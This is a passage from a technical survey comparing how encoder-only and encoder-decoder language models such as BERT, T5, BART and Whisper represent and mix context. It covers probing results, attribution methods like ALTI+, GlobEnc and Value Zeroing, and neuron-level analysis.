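On the two tasks with one label per text, the extracted encoder trails by about a point. On the three tasks with a label for every word, it trails by up to 6 points in English and 17 in other languages. Tay's observation therefore holds for classifying whole texts but not for labelling words. Soltan and colleagues suggest that masked training helps with word labels because it uses the vectors of individual tokens directly.

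To test whether the decoder causes the gap, Soltan and colleagues tried to force more of the work onto the encoder by shrinking the decoder from 12 layers to two and then one. This gave no consistent benefit. Putting a mask symbol wherever text had been removed did not help the encoder trained with the 12-layer decoder either. Extra masked training nearly closed the gap in identifying the details of English requests, but it made results on entailment worse. They did not vary the pre-training seed, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

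The training objective remains a plausible cause. The BART-style decoder has to produce every token, so over the same number of updates it made almost seven times as many predictions as the masked model. But most of those tokens were still visible in the input, and copying them requires little from the encoder. Li and colleagues' results also support this explanation. After fine-tuning, their denoising encoder scored 3.6 points below the masked model on English part of speech, while their translation encoder matched it. In that experiment, then, an encoder trained with a decoder could still be good at labelling words.

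Soltan and colleagues also did the reverse, attaching a new decoder to the masked encoder. With the encoder frozen throughout, this model scored 82.0 on turning English requests into structured commands, compared with 83.4 for the model whose encoder and decoder had trained together. When they let the encoder train for the final 150,000 updates, the score rose to 83.3. So a decoder can make good use of vectors from a masked encoder, even though that encoder was first trained without a decoder.

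*Encoder-Decoder Gemma* (Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues, 2025) compares two training objectives for Google's T5Gemma, an encoder-decoder model whose two stacks both start from the weights of Gemma 2, a decoder-only model. The researchers let the encoder attend in both directions and trained the model further on up to 2 trillion tokens. One version learned to continue a text from its first half while imitating a teacher model's predictions. The other used UL2, a mixture of denoising tasks. With 2 billion parameters per stack, the encoders of both versions scored 88.1 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, after pre-training. After instruction tuning, the UL2 encoder scored 90.5 and the other 88.3. At 9 billion parameters per stack, the scores differed by at most 0.4 points, and neither version was consistently better.

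Attention direction mattered more. When Zhang and colleagues kept the 2-billion-parameter encoder causal, its average across the benchmarks for instruction-tuned models fell from 46.4 to 41.7. Bidirectional attention therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the gain over the original decoder-only model, which scored 39.0. Attention direction, and not only the training objective, may also help explain why Voita and colleagues' left-to-right model differed from the others.

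Zhang and colleagues did not train an encoder-only model for comparison, but another paper describes one that also starts from Gemma 2. *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025) presents Gemma Encoder, which has bidirectional attention and no decoder. Its 2-billion-parameter version averages 85.9 on seven SuperGLUE tasks. T5Gemma scores 88.1, but it had long additional training and the two teams read the vectors out differently, so the gap does not measure what a decoder adds. Because both encoders start from Gemma 2, they would still be a better pair for probing than BERT and T5. A later version of T5Gemma, *T5Gemma 2* (2025), drops the teacher model and uses UL2 alone, so using it in the comparison would remove one more difference in training.

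### Ettin as a model for a paired suite

*Seq vs Seq* provides properly matched pairs of models in its Ettin suite, though they pair encoder-only models with decoder-only models, not encoder-decoder ones. The pairs range from 17 million to 1 billion parameters and were trained on up to 2 trillion tokens of open data. The two models in each pair have the same layers, width, data and training schedule, and differ only in their objective and direction of attention. The suite includes 236 checkpoints per model, one every 8.5 billion tokens, and the order of the training data. Researchers can therefore investigate when a difference appeared and what data the models had just been trained on.

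The encoders do better at classification and the decoders at generating text. On MNLI, an entailment task, the encoder with 150 million parameters scores 89.2 and the decoder with 400 million scores 88.2. The Ettin team also trained finished decoders on a masked objective for another 50 billion tokens, but they did not catch up with the original encoders. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025), another controlled comparison, had found that left-to-right training followed by masked training was more data-efficient. The Ettin team attributes the disagreement to the other study's smaller budget of 100 billion tokens, because models learn from every token in left-to-right training and from only a fraction of them in masked training. If that is right, the result of even a perfectly matched comparison can depend on how long the models are trained.

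Matched models may also be tested in different ways. In a case study of gender bias, the Ettin encoders chose gender-neutral pronouns more often than the decoders. The encoders predicted a masked pronoun, while the decoders scored complete sentences that differed in the pronoun. The sentence with the lowest perplexity, meaning the one the model assigned the highest probability, counted as the decoder's choice. Some of the difference in results could come from the different tests.

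Nobody appears to have released a suite on this scale that pairs encoder-only with encoder-decoder models. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026), a layer-by-layer study of 25 models that include T5 and BART, uses released checkpoints that were trained differently. On a smaller scale, *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) trained a BERT, a T5 and two other models, each with about 14 million parameters, on one Chinese corpus. BERT had the best average of the four on language understanding and on cognitive modelling. However, the T5 splits its parameters between its encoder and decoder, so its encoder is smaller than BERT and a comparison of the two encoders would be uneven.

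*Learning from Child-Directed Speech in Two-Language Scenarios* (2026) uses small models to test whether an effect of training data carries over between architectures. Several encoder-only models and a small T5 all did better on semantic tasks after training on Wikipedia than after training on speech addressed to children. The T5 scored lower overall, which the study attributes to its size.

A suite of four models could address this question. The main comparison would be between two encoders of identical shape, one that predicts masked words directly and one that passes its output to a T5-style decoder, which writes the same words. A third model, trained with ordinary span corruption, would show the effect of longer spans, and a fourth, trained on translation, would connect the results to the work of Voita and colleagues. Each model would need at least three pre-training seeds, because the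 differences between seeds are needed to judge whether a difference between architectures is large. With six layers and a width of 512, the size Voita and colleagues used in 2019, the twelve training runs would take little compute by 2026 standards.

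## Attribution and context mixing across self-attention and cross-attention

An attribution score would explain something different in BERT and T5 even if Google had trained them on the same text, because T5 bases its predictions on both its input and the text it has already written. Suppose we hide the verb in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". BERT receives "The keys to the cabinet ■ on the table" and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability at the masked position. T5 receives "The keys to the cabinet ① on the table" and writes text to fill the gap. It might write "① are lying ②", where the second sentinel marks the end of the gap.

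BERT's answer is one probability, $p(\text{are}\mid x)$, which depends only on the masked sentence $x$. T5's answer is a product. Writing $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the two sentinels, the part after the first sentinel is

$$p(\text{are}\mid s_1,x)\;\cdot\;p(\text{lying}\mid s_1,\text{are},x)\;\cdot\;p(s_2\mid s_1,\text{are},\text{lying},x).$$

Every factor depends on both the source sentence and the prefix, which is the text T5 has already generated. For example, "lying" is a natural continuation after "are", but after "have" T5 would more likely generate "been". The last factor, for ending the gap, has no equivalent in BERT because each mask stands for exactly one token.

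The two models are closest at the first word after the sentinel, where T5's prefix contains only a start symbol and $s_1$. These symbols carry no information about this sentence, but a method can still assign them part of the score.

Some attribution methods score a token's effect on the probability of a chosen word, such as "is" or "are". Others, called context-mixing methods, score how much one token's vector contributes to another's. They explain the vector from which the model computes its prediction, so their scores are the same whichever word is chosen.

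### Following information through an encoder

A single layer's attention weights show which vectors a token reads, but above the first layer those vectors are already mixtures. If the masked position takes half of its new vector from "cabinet", and "cabinet" took 0.4 of its own from "keys" one layer earlier, then 0.2 of the result comes from "keys" by that route. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, adds up all such routes by multiplying one matrix per layer:

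$$\hat A_l=\tfrac12\bar A_l+\tfrac12 I,\qquad \tilde A_1=\hat A_1,\qquad \tilde A_l=\hat A_l\,\tilde A_{l-1}.$$

Here $\bar A_l$ is the attention matrix of layer $l$, averaged over heads, and the identity matrix $I$ stands for the residual connection. In the final matrix, the row for the masked position shows how much each input token contributed to that position.

Rollout makes two crude assumptions. It gives the residual connection exactly half of every update, and it treats an attention weight as a contribution, although the vector that the weight multiplies may be tiny. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, correct both for encoder-only models. They build on work by Kobayashi and colleagues, who measured the length of what token $j$ actually adds to token $i$, summed over heads:

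$$\Big\lVert\sum_h a^h_{ij}\,x_jW^h_VW^h_O\Big\rVert .$$

The residual connection adds $x_i$ itself to token $i$'s own contribution. Normalisation becomes linear once the standard deviation of the full sum is known, so it can also be divided among tokens. One subtracts the mean from each token's part, divides by that shared standard deviation and multiplies by the learned gains. GlobEnc does this for both normalisation steps in a BERT layer and combines the layers by rollout. The feed-forward sub-layer is non-linear and cannot be divided this way, so GlobEnc keeps only the residual path around it.

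To see which parts matter, Modarressi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on three classification tasks and compared each version's scores with gradient-based scores for the same inputs. The table gives the average rank correlation.

| What the score for each layer includes | Sentiment (SST-2) | Entailment (MNLI) | Hate speech (HateXplain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights and a fixed half for the residual (ordinary rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
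| Lengths of the added vectors | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Lengths and the actual residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, with the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same, with both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Ordinary rollout is close to useless by this standard. Its rankings are uncorrelated or slightly negatively correlated with the gradient scores, which is hard to defend even though the correlation measures agreement with another attribution method rather than with a known truth.

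The fourth row matters most for a comparison with T5. Including one normalisation step and omitting the other is far worse than omitting both. Unlike BERT, T5 does not normalise the running sum, so its normalisation belongs inside the term for the added vector and the residual stays unscaled. Running GlobEnc code for BERT on T5's encoder would therefore put the normalisation in the wrong place, and the table suggests that this mistake can ruin the scores.

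ALTI, a method from the same year, replaces vector length with distance. Let $T_i(x_j)$ be the part of token $i$'s new vector $\tilde x_i$ that comes from token $j$, with the residual counted under $j=i$. The contribution of $j$ to $i$ is

$$c_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{\max\!\left(0,\;\lVert\tilde x_i\rVert_1-\lVert\tilde x_i-T_i(x_j)\rVert_1\right)}{\sum_k\max\!\left(0,\;\lVert\tilde x_i\rVert_1-\lVert\tilde x_i-T_i(x_k)\rVert_1\right)},$$

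where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values. Suppose a new vector (3, 2) is the sum of (5, 1) from one token and (−2, 1) from another. The vector (5, 1) lies 3 units from the result, which is less than the result's own size of 5, so its token gets a positive score. The vector (−2, 1) lies 6 units away, so its token gets zero and the first token receives the whole contribution. Measured by ordinary length, the second token would have received about 30%. ALTI thus ignores a token that mostly works against the result, which makes for cleaner maps but hides the fact that the token had an effect.

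Multiplying the contribution matrices of all layers gives the share of each input token in each final encoder state. In *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) found that a source token supplies 41% of the final state at its own position in a six-layer German-English translation encoder, and over 47% in the 12-layer encoder of M2M, a translation model for 100 languages. They cite a figure of about 10% that Brunner and colleagues had reported for an encoder-only model. Brunner and colleagues measured sensitivity through gradients, so the gap reflects differences in both model and method. It therefore doesn't establish that an encoder preserves its tokens better when paired with a decoder, though Voita and colleagues found something similar with mutual information. Running ALTI on BERT would show how much of the gap comes from the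 models.

### Splitting a prediction between source and prefix

Rollout and ALTI must be modified to work on a decoder. In self-attention, a token's residual belongs to one of the tokens being read, but in cross-attention the keys are encoder states and the residual comes from the decoder. Ferrando and colleagues address this in ALTI+ by giving the residual its own column in the contribution matrix. The cross-attention output is then the sum of one part for each encoder state and one part for everything that came through the decoder. The decoder's self-attention, just below, has already divided the decoder part among the prefix positions, so multiplying that part by each position's share gives the position's contribution.

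Each decoder layer $l$ therefore yields two matrices. $E^l$ holds the contributions of the encoder states to each output position and $P^l$ those of the prefix positions, and a row of both together sums to one. If $C^{\text{enc}}$ is the matrix of the whole encoder, the source contributions build up as

$$S^1=E^1C^{\text{enc}},\qquad S^l=E^lC^{\text{enc}}+P^l S^{l-1},$$

and the prefix contributions are the product $P^L\cdots P^1$.

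A small example shows why the encoder matrix is necessary. Suppose the source has two tokens. Encoder state 1 draws 0.8 from token 1 and 0.2 from token 2, while state 2 draws 0.6 from token 1 and 0.4 from token 2. A decoder with a single layer makes a prediction that draws 0.1 from state 1, 0.6 from state 2 and 0.3 from the prefix. The source tokens then receive

$$\text{token 1: }0.1\times0.8+0.6\times0.6=0.44,\qquad \text{token 2: }0.1\times0.2+0.6\times0.4=0.26 .$$

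Token 1 contributes more than token 2, because state 2 consists mostly of information from token 1. A heat map of the cross-attention step would make token 2 look decisive, since that step puts six times as much weight on state 2 as on state 1. The remaining 0.3 comes from the prefix, which a method that scores only the source would miss.

The term $P^lS^{l-1}$ accounts for source information that arrives through the prefix positions. If a second decoder layer has the same proportions, and the prefix position it reads already contains the mixture just computed, token 1's share rises to 0.44 + 0.3 × 0.44 = 0.572, token 2's rises to 0.338, and the prefix's falls to 0.09.

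The prefix share therefore depends heavily on depth. If every layer takes 90% of its input from the decoder's side, the prefix accounts for 53% of the result after six layers (the decoder depth of T5-small), 28% after 12 (T5-base) and 8% after 24 (T5-large). A smaller prefix share in T5-large than in T5-small would therefore not by itself show that the larger model relies less on its own output. Comparisons within one model don't have this problem.

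Ferrando and colleagues make their comparisons within models. They forced their German-English model to hallucinate by inserting an unknown-word symbol into the prefix. They counted a translation as a hallucination if its score on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell from at least 20 to at most 3. The source contribution dropped sharply during these hallucinations. The source also contributed less when M2M translated from English into Zulu or Xhosa than into French or Spanish. The researchers suggest that a prefix in a language with little training data disturbs the model much as the unknown-word symbol does, but they call for more research.

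ALTI+ also helps explain why raw cross-attention often gives most of its weight to the end-of-sentence symbol. The symbol's value vectors have almost no length, so attending to it adds almost nothing. In nearly every decoder layer, the weight on the symbol rises together with the contribution of the residual. The decoder apparently attends to the symbol when the next token depends on the text already written, as with the second half of a split word. Reading only the raw weights would make such a prediction appear to depend on the end of the source.

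The researchers also compared the cross-attention contributions with word alignments that people had marked in 508 sentence pairs. The error rate was 47.7% for raw attention weights, 41.4% for vector lengths and 38.8% for the ALTI+ contributions. They note that a faithful explanation need not resemble a human alignment, so these error rates are weaker evidence than they look.

Dividing attribution between source and prefix misses the source's indirect influence through the prefix, whatever formula is used. For example, T5 generates "are" because the source contains "keys". When T5 then predicts "lying", ALTI+ counts the contribution of "are" as part of the prefix's share, although the source determined that word. The source share measures only the source's direct contribution to each prediction.

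ALTI+ also stops at the last vector before the softmax, so it can't explain why a model preferred "are" to "is". Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, bring in the chosen output by weighting each attention matrix with its gradient:

$$\bar A=\operatorname{mean}_h\big[(\nabla A\odot A)^+\big],$$

where $\nabla A$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the attention weights, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and the plus sign removes negative values. For an encoder, they start with the identity matrix and add $\bar A R$ to the relevance matrix $R$ at each layer. For a decoder, they keep one matrix for decoder-to-decoder relevance and another for decoder-to-encoder relevance. Their encoder-decoder test case is a model that detects objects in images. Its decoder tokens stand for objects, not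 for words it has already produced, so it has no prefix in T5's sense. On T5, one would have to read both matrices, and nothing in the rules puts the two on a common scale.

Some comparisons leave out cross-attention. Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Attention Interaction in Transformers for Interpreting TCR-pMHC Binding*, tested their own method for cross-attention against older methods on a model of immune-receptor binding. They applied the older attention-based methods only to the self-attention layers, because those methods don't cover other layers. In T5, the same approach would ignore cross-attention, which is the only route by which the input reaches the prediction.

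### Agreement in spoken French

The best evidence that the two architectures mix context differently comes from speech recognition. In spoken French, *livre* ("book") and *livres* ("books") sound the same. To transcribe *Elle a perdu les livres* ("She lost the books") correctly, a model must use another word to determine the final "s", here the plural article *les*, which sounds different from the singular *le*. In *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) used such homophones to test context-mixing scores because they knew in advance which word determined the spelling.

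The study used 1,000 utterances from a public collection of recorded French. The cue and target are an article and a noun in 720 of them, a pronoun and a verb in 257, and a noun phrase and a verb in the other 23. All five models had transcribed both cue and target correctly in every utterance. Three of the models are sizes of Whisper, OpenAI's encoder-decoder speech recogniser, with 6, 12 and 24 layers per stack. The other two are encoder-only models of the wav2vec 2.0 family with 24 layers, fine-tuned to transcribe French. These two turn the vectors of short audio frames directly into text.

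The researchers used three scores. The first is the raw attention weight and the second is the length of the weighted value vector, much as in GlobEnc's starting point. The third is Value Zeroing, which some of the same researchers had introduced for text models. It sets the value vector of token $j$ to zero in one layer, leaves all queries and keys as they were, and recomputes the layer's output for token $i$. The score is the cosine distance between the new output and the original:

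$$\text{VZ}_{i\leftarrow j}=1-\cos\!\left(\tilde x_i^{\,\neg j},\,\tilde x_i\right).$$

The homophone paper prints this formula without "1 −". Without that term, a word whose removal changes nothing would get the highest score, and the paper's description makes clear that the score should measure change. Value Zeroing recomputes the whole layer, so it includes the feed-forward sub-layer that GlobEnc and ALTI skip, but it needs a separate computation for every token it removes. Because it relies on cosine, a few large dimensions can also mask a real change, as they can in distance-based probes. Both families here normalise before each sub-layer, so the placement of normalisation can't explain a difference between them.

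For speech, Mohebbi and colleagues grouped the frames that belong to each word, about 19 per word, and scaled each word's scores to sum to one. The cue contribution is the share that falls on the cue. Their main plots compare a wav2vec 2.0 model pre-trained on 53 languages with the largest of the three Whisper models. In the encoder-only wav2vec 2.0 model, the cue enters the target word in the middle layers, most strongly at layers 10, 12 and 15. In Whisper's encoder, the cue contribution is hardly above that of an untrained model, apart from a slight rise at layers 19 to 21 and 23 to 24. Whisper's decoder draws strongly on the cue, through self-attention to the written *les* in its prefix, not through cross-attention to the sound. Value Zeroing and the vector-length score largely agree on this, while raw attention is nearly uniform and so shows little.

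A probe for singular or plural gives similar results for the encoders. Its accuracy spikes around layer 10 in the wav2vec 2.0 models and rises slowly in Whisper's encoders, with a jump at layer 20 in the largest. In Whisper's decoders the probe is almost perfect, but it is also very accurate in untrained decoders. The researchers infer that the probe recognises the written word, so the decoder result is not evidence about agreement.

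They then tested the models' behaviour by removing the cue. Silencing it in the recording made the encoder-only models much less confident in the target. Whisper's confidence barely changed when they silenced the cue but left *les* in the prefix. Its confidence fell sharply when they kept the recording intact but replaced *les* in the prefix with an unknown-word symbol.

The encoder-only models have no prefix, so a correct final "s" requires that information about *les* reach the frames of *livres*. Their result is therefore close to inevitable and serves mainly as a check that the scores work. The result for Whisper is more informative because Whisper could have used either the prefix or the frames.

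The removal test has a weakness, because Whisper's confidence might drop after an unknown-word symbol wherever the symbol appears. Ferrando and colleagues made a translation model hallucinate by inserting such a symbol into the prefix. Replacing a word other than the cue with the symbol would show how much of the drop is specific to agreement. Replacing *les* with *le* would be a better test, since a model that uses the article for agreement should then give *livre* the higher probability.

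There are larger reasons not to carry the finding over to BERT and T5. The speech models differ in supervision as well as architecture: Whisper was trained on transcribed speech from the start, whereas the wav2vec 2.0 models were trained first on unlabelled audio and only then on transcripts. Whisper's decoder may also rely on the written cue simply because it is easier to use than the audio. In "The keys to the cabinet ① on the table", where ① marks the masked verb, T5's decoder never writes the cue "keys", so it can get the plural from the source only through cross-attention. BART's decoder writes "The keys to the cabinet" before it reaches the verb, so it could get the plural from its own output, as Whisper does.

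If the result depends on whether the cue is in the prefix, BART should behave like Whisper on this sentence, and T5's encoder should behave more like BERT's. If the decoder handles agreement in every encoder-decoder model, T5's encoder should also show a weak cue contribution. Nobody seems to have run this comparison, although applying Value Zeroing to the three text models would be enough.

### Discourse trees from single attention heads

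Huber and Carenini (2022), in *Towards Understanding Large-Scale Discourse Structures in Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared BERT and BART more directly, though only through their attention weights. They asked whether the attention between clauses in a long document reflects the document's discourse structure. To get past the models' length limits, they moved a window through the document one token at a time, averaged the overlapping attention matrices, and averaged the result over the tokens of each clause. They used standard parsing algorithms to turn the resulting matrix into a tree, assuming that clauses with high mutual attention belong close together. They built a separate tree for each attention head and compared these trees with those of human annotators.

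The table shows the best head of each model. Span scores measure agreement on which clauses group together, and link scores measure agreement on which clause depends on which. RST-DT contains newspaper articles, and GUM contains texts from 12 genres.

| Source of the trees | RST-DT, spans | RST-DT, links | GUM, spans | GUM, links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 35.7 | 45.3 | 33.0 | 45.2 |
| BART-large encoder | 39.1 | 41.7 | 31.8 | 41.8 |
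| Untrained BERT | 25.5 | 13.3 | 23.2 | 12.4 |
| Untrained BART | 25.3 | 12.5 | 23.2 | 12.2 |
| Each clause linked to its neighbour | – | 40.4 | – | 41.7 |

BERT leads on three of the four measures, although BART-large has almost four times as many parameters. Huber and Carenini suggest that BART's decoder may hold part of the discourse structure, or that BART's larger number of heads dilutes that structure. They left the decoder and cross-attention for future work, so the first explanation remains untested. The second is a doubtful explanation for these scores because they picked each model's best head on the test documents themselves. Having 192 encoder heads to choose from, compared with BERT's 144, should help BART if anything.

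In predicting links between clauses, BART's best head is barely better than a rule that links each clause to its neighbour. The head may simply attend to nearby text without capturing discourse structure. BERT beats the rule by 3.5 to 4.9 points, which is more convincing but still a modest gain.

Fine-tuning lowered BERT's scores or left them unchanged, and it raised most of BART's. But BERT was fine-tuned for sentiment and entailment, and BART for summarisation and question answering, so the difference can't be attributed to architecture. The trees also come from raw attention weights, which did badly in every test so far that compared them with other scores. A high weight between two clauses doesn't establish that information passed between them. Repeating the analysis with Value Zeroing or ALTI scores would show whether BERT's small lead remains.

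### Attribution maps as hints for a second model

In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) judged attribution methods by whether their scores help another model learn. They computed maps of which source tokens mattered for which target tokens in a trained translation model, the teacher. They then trained a smaller student model from scratch on 220,000 sentence pairs, combining the maps with its attention scores. If a map captures something real about how the teacher translates, the student should translate better with it.

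The researchers tried eight attribution methods, two teachers and four ways of combining the attribution maps with the student's attention. They inserted the maps into either the student's encoder self-attention or its cross-attention. The next table gives BLEU scores for maps from the Marian teacher, multiplied into the attention scores.

| Map | German, encoder | German, cross | French, encoder | French, cross | Arabic, encoder | Arabic, cross |
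|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 25.8 | 27.0 | 27.0 | 40.7 | 40.7 |
| Attention weights | 45.8 | 25.6 | 55.8 | 19.9 | 66.4 | 26.3 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.8 | 24.7 | 54.1 | 26.3 | 68.7 | 42.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 28.5 | 40.1 | 31.7 | 54.2 | 29.6 |
| GradientSHAP | 29.1 | 21.8 | 33.5 | 25.2 | 48.1 | 28.3 |

The teacher's maps helped a lot in the encoder but rarely in cross-attention, even though a map from source to target describes what cross-attention does, while encoder self-attention relates source tokens only to each other. This result does not show that the encoder contributes most to translation, because the teacher produced each map with access to the target sentence, so the map contains information about the answer, such as its length and word order. The student receives the map at test time too, and in the encoder all of this information is available before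 the student generates its first word.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up is idealised and use the scores only to rank methods. They suggest that the failure in cross-attention arises because the map fixes which source tokens matter for, say, the fifth target word, while the student may have written something else by then. This is another instance of the prefix problem, in which an attribution to the source holds for one particular prefix and becomes misleading when the prefix changes.

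Random maps and nearly diagonal maps lowered BLEU, so the gains require information about the sentence pair. But these controls don't show whether that information is about how the teacher works or about the reference translation. Maps that the teacher computed for a different correct translation of the same sentence would be a better control.

Even the ranking of methods needs caution. The researchers also trained a transformer to predict the maps, and a method's BLEU gain closely tracked how often this transformer recovered the three highest-scoring source tokens in that method's maps, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.97. The test may therefore favour maps that are easy for a transformer to predict, whether or not they describe the teacher faithfully. With the second teacher, mBART, raw attention was much less useful because it concentrated on the last source token, much like the end-of-sentence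 weights in Ferrando and colleagues' model. Value Zeroing still did well, reaching 51.4 on German against 39.0 for attention. This is a good reason to prefer Value Zeroing for encoder-decoder models, though the study did not test an encoder-only model.

### Gradients, Shapley values and tests of faithfulness

Gradient methods are easy to apply to encoder-decoder models, because one can differentiate the next word's probability with respect to both source and prefix embeddings. It is harder to tell whether the two sets of scores are on the same scale. A source embedding influences the output through the whole encoder and then cross-attention, while a prefix embedding enters the decoder directly. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that gradient maps were more diffuse for mBART, with 12 layers per stack, than for Marian, with six. They suggest that gradients become less sharp as they pass through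 more layers. If so, gradients could understate how precisely T5 uses particular source words compared with prefix words.

Integrated gradients adds up the gradient along a straight path from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The attribution scores sum to $f(x)-f(x')$, the change in output from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. For T5, the researcher must decide whether the baseline replaces only the source or the decoder prefix as well. If the prefix stays fixed, the scores measure only the source's contribution given that prefix.

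A token's Shapley value is the average change in the output from adding that token, taken over every possible order of adding the tokens. With $n$ source tokens and $m$ prefix tokens, there are $2^{n+m}$ subsets, so practical versions rely on sampling. GradientSHAP, for example, averages gradients over random baselines and random points on the path from each baseline to the input.

Shapley values do have an advantage when the source and prefix contain the same information, as in the French example. Suppose a model writes *livres* correctly unless it lacks both the sound of *les* in the source and its spelling in the prefix. Removing one cue at a time changes nothing, so both score zero. The Shapley value of each is one half, because the first cue added makes the whole difference and each cue comes first in half of the orders. Holding the prefix fixed gives the sound a score of zero again.

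The usual tests of faithfulness remove tokens too. Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's confidence falls without the highest-scoring tokens, and sufficiency measures how much confidence remains with those tokens alone. For BERT, a natural way to remove a word is to replace it with the mask symbol, which appeared throughout its pre-training. The equivalent symbol in T5's source is a sentinel, which marks a gap for the decoder to fill. Adding a sentinel before the original gap would also change the order in which T5 fills the gaps. T5's decoder has no mask symbol. Equal drops in confidence may therefore result from very different disturbances to the two models.

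For generated text, researchers can keep the prefix fixed and record the change in the next word's log-probability, or let the model generate a new answer and compare it with the original. Only the first method has a counterpart in BERT. Alignment error, measured against human annotation, applies to translation and tests whether an explanation looks plausible. The student test of Nourbakhsh and colleagues could in principle work for encoder-only classifiers, since Pruthi and colleagues had already used token scores to help train models on classification tasks.

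### Making two scores comparable

A fair comparison of BERT with T5 starts by giving both the same choice. For "The keys to the cabinet", the quantity to explain could be

$$\log p(\text{are})-\log p(\text{is})=z_{\text{are}}-z_{\text{is}},$$

where $z$ is a word's score before the softmax. The rest of the vocabulary cancels out, so it no longer matters that T5 spreads its probability over different alternatives, including sentinels. Both words should be single tokens in both vocabularies, and T5 should make the choice directly after the first sentinel, where the prefix is the same for every sentence. Gradients and Shapley values can explain this difference directly. ALTI+ and GlobEnc can't, because they do not distinguish between output words.

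For context-mixing scores, the researcher should report T5's prefix share and then rescale the source scores to sum to one. In the earlier example, 0.44 and 0.26 become 0.63 and 0.37, which can be compared with BERT's scores for the same two words. Without this step, every source word would look less important in T5 than in BERT just because the prefix accounts for part of T5's total. The researcher also has to compute the scores using each model's own normalisation, and should add up the scores for the pieces of a split word before comparing.

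An untrained copy of each model is a further check. Mohebbi and colleagues needed one to see that Whisper's encoder hardly used the cue, and Huber and Carenini's untrained models show how much of a tree score a model can get without training. If "keys" gets 0.3 in BERT and 0.2 in T5, but 0.2 and 0.1 in the untrained copies, training added 0.1 in both. Comparing ranks is safer than comparing score sizes, since depth alone can shrink a score. "Keys" can outrank "cabinet" in both models even when the two models' scores have no common scale.

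## Comparing single neurons and whole layers between models

Probing, attribution and context mixing mostly treat a token's vector as a single object. A researcher can also ask which numbers in the vector encode a property, such as "keys" being plural, and whether such properties are distributed across the vector in the same way in BERT and T5.

### Why neuron 300 has no counterpart

A "neuron" can mean either an output dimension of a layer or a unit inside its feed-forward sub-layer. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) uses the word for output dimensions. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) uses it for any single output of any component, including each of the 64 outputs of an attention head.

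The numbering of neurons is arbitrary for both kinds. Swapping columns 300 and 2,011 of $W_{\text{in}}$ and the matching rows of $W_{\text{out}}$ exchanges two feed-forward units, but the layer still computes the same function. Training starts from random weights, so which unit takes on which role is random. One can also renumber the output dimensions, as long as every matrix that reads or writes them uses the new order.

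T5's output dimensions are arbitrary in another way, because one can rotate all of its vectors and adjust the weight matrices without changing its predictions. Each output dimension is then a mixture of the old ones. This works because T5's normalisation divides a vector by its root mean square, which rotation doesn't change, and one can fold the learned gains into the next weight matrix. It doesn't work in BERT, where the gains rescale each dimension of the running sum itself, or for feed-forward units in either model, because of the non-linear function $g$. A single output dimension may therefore mean more in BERT than in T5. Training can still favour particular axes in T5, since common optimisers scale the update of each weight separately.

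### Ranking neurons with a probe

Without a natural pairing, researchers often ask how many neurons a property needs. Durrani and colleagues answer this with a ranking method that builds on *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018):

1. They join a word's vectors from all layers into one long vector. BERT-base has an embedding layer and 12 others, which makes 9,984 neurons.
2. They train a linear classifier on these vectors to predict a label $t_i$ for each word $w_i$, such as its part of speech. Its weights $\theta$ minimise

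$$-\sum_i\log P_\theta(t_i\mid w_i)+\lambda_1\lVert\theta\rVert_1+\lambda_2\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2 .$$

3. For each label, they sort the neurons by absolute weight and take the top ones that together hold a small share of the total weight. They pool these neurons over all labels, then raise the share until the set has the size they want.
4. They retrain the classifier on the top neurons alone, adding 1% of the neurons at a time, until its accuracy is within about half a point of the accuracy with all of them.

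The two penalties together form elastic-net regularisation. Suppose two neurons carry the same signal and their weights must sum to 1. The $\lambda_1$ penalty is the same however the classifier divides this weight. With that penalty alone, one neuron may get all the weight and the other none, so a neuron could rank last merely because it duplicates another. The squared penalty favours sharing, since it falls from 1 to 0.5 when the weight is split equally.

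The table gives the number of neurons each model needed and their share of the model's total. ELMo is an older recurrent model, and T-ELMo is its transformer version. CCG supertags are the detailed grammatical categories that Voita and colleagues also used.

| Task | BERT | XLNet | T-ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 9,984 | 9,984 | 7,168 | 3,072 |
| Part of speech | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 430 (6%) | 368 (12%) |
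| Semantic tags | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 716 (10%) | 307 (10%) |
| Phrase chunks | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) | 860 (12%) | 983 (32%) |
| CCG supertags | 1,500 (15%) | 1,500 (15%) | 2,365 (33%) | 1,014 (33%) |

Grammatical structure takes more neurons than part of speech in every model. BERT and XLNet need the same number of neurons for each property, though the search used steps of about 100 neurons, so smaller differences might not show up. However, Durrani and colleagues found that the neurons for different properties are more separate in XLNet.

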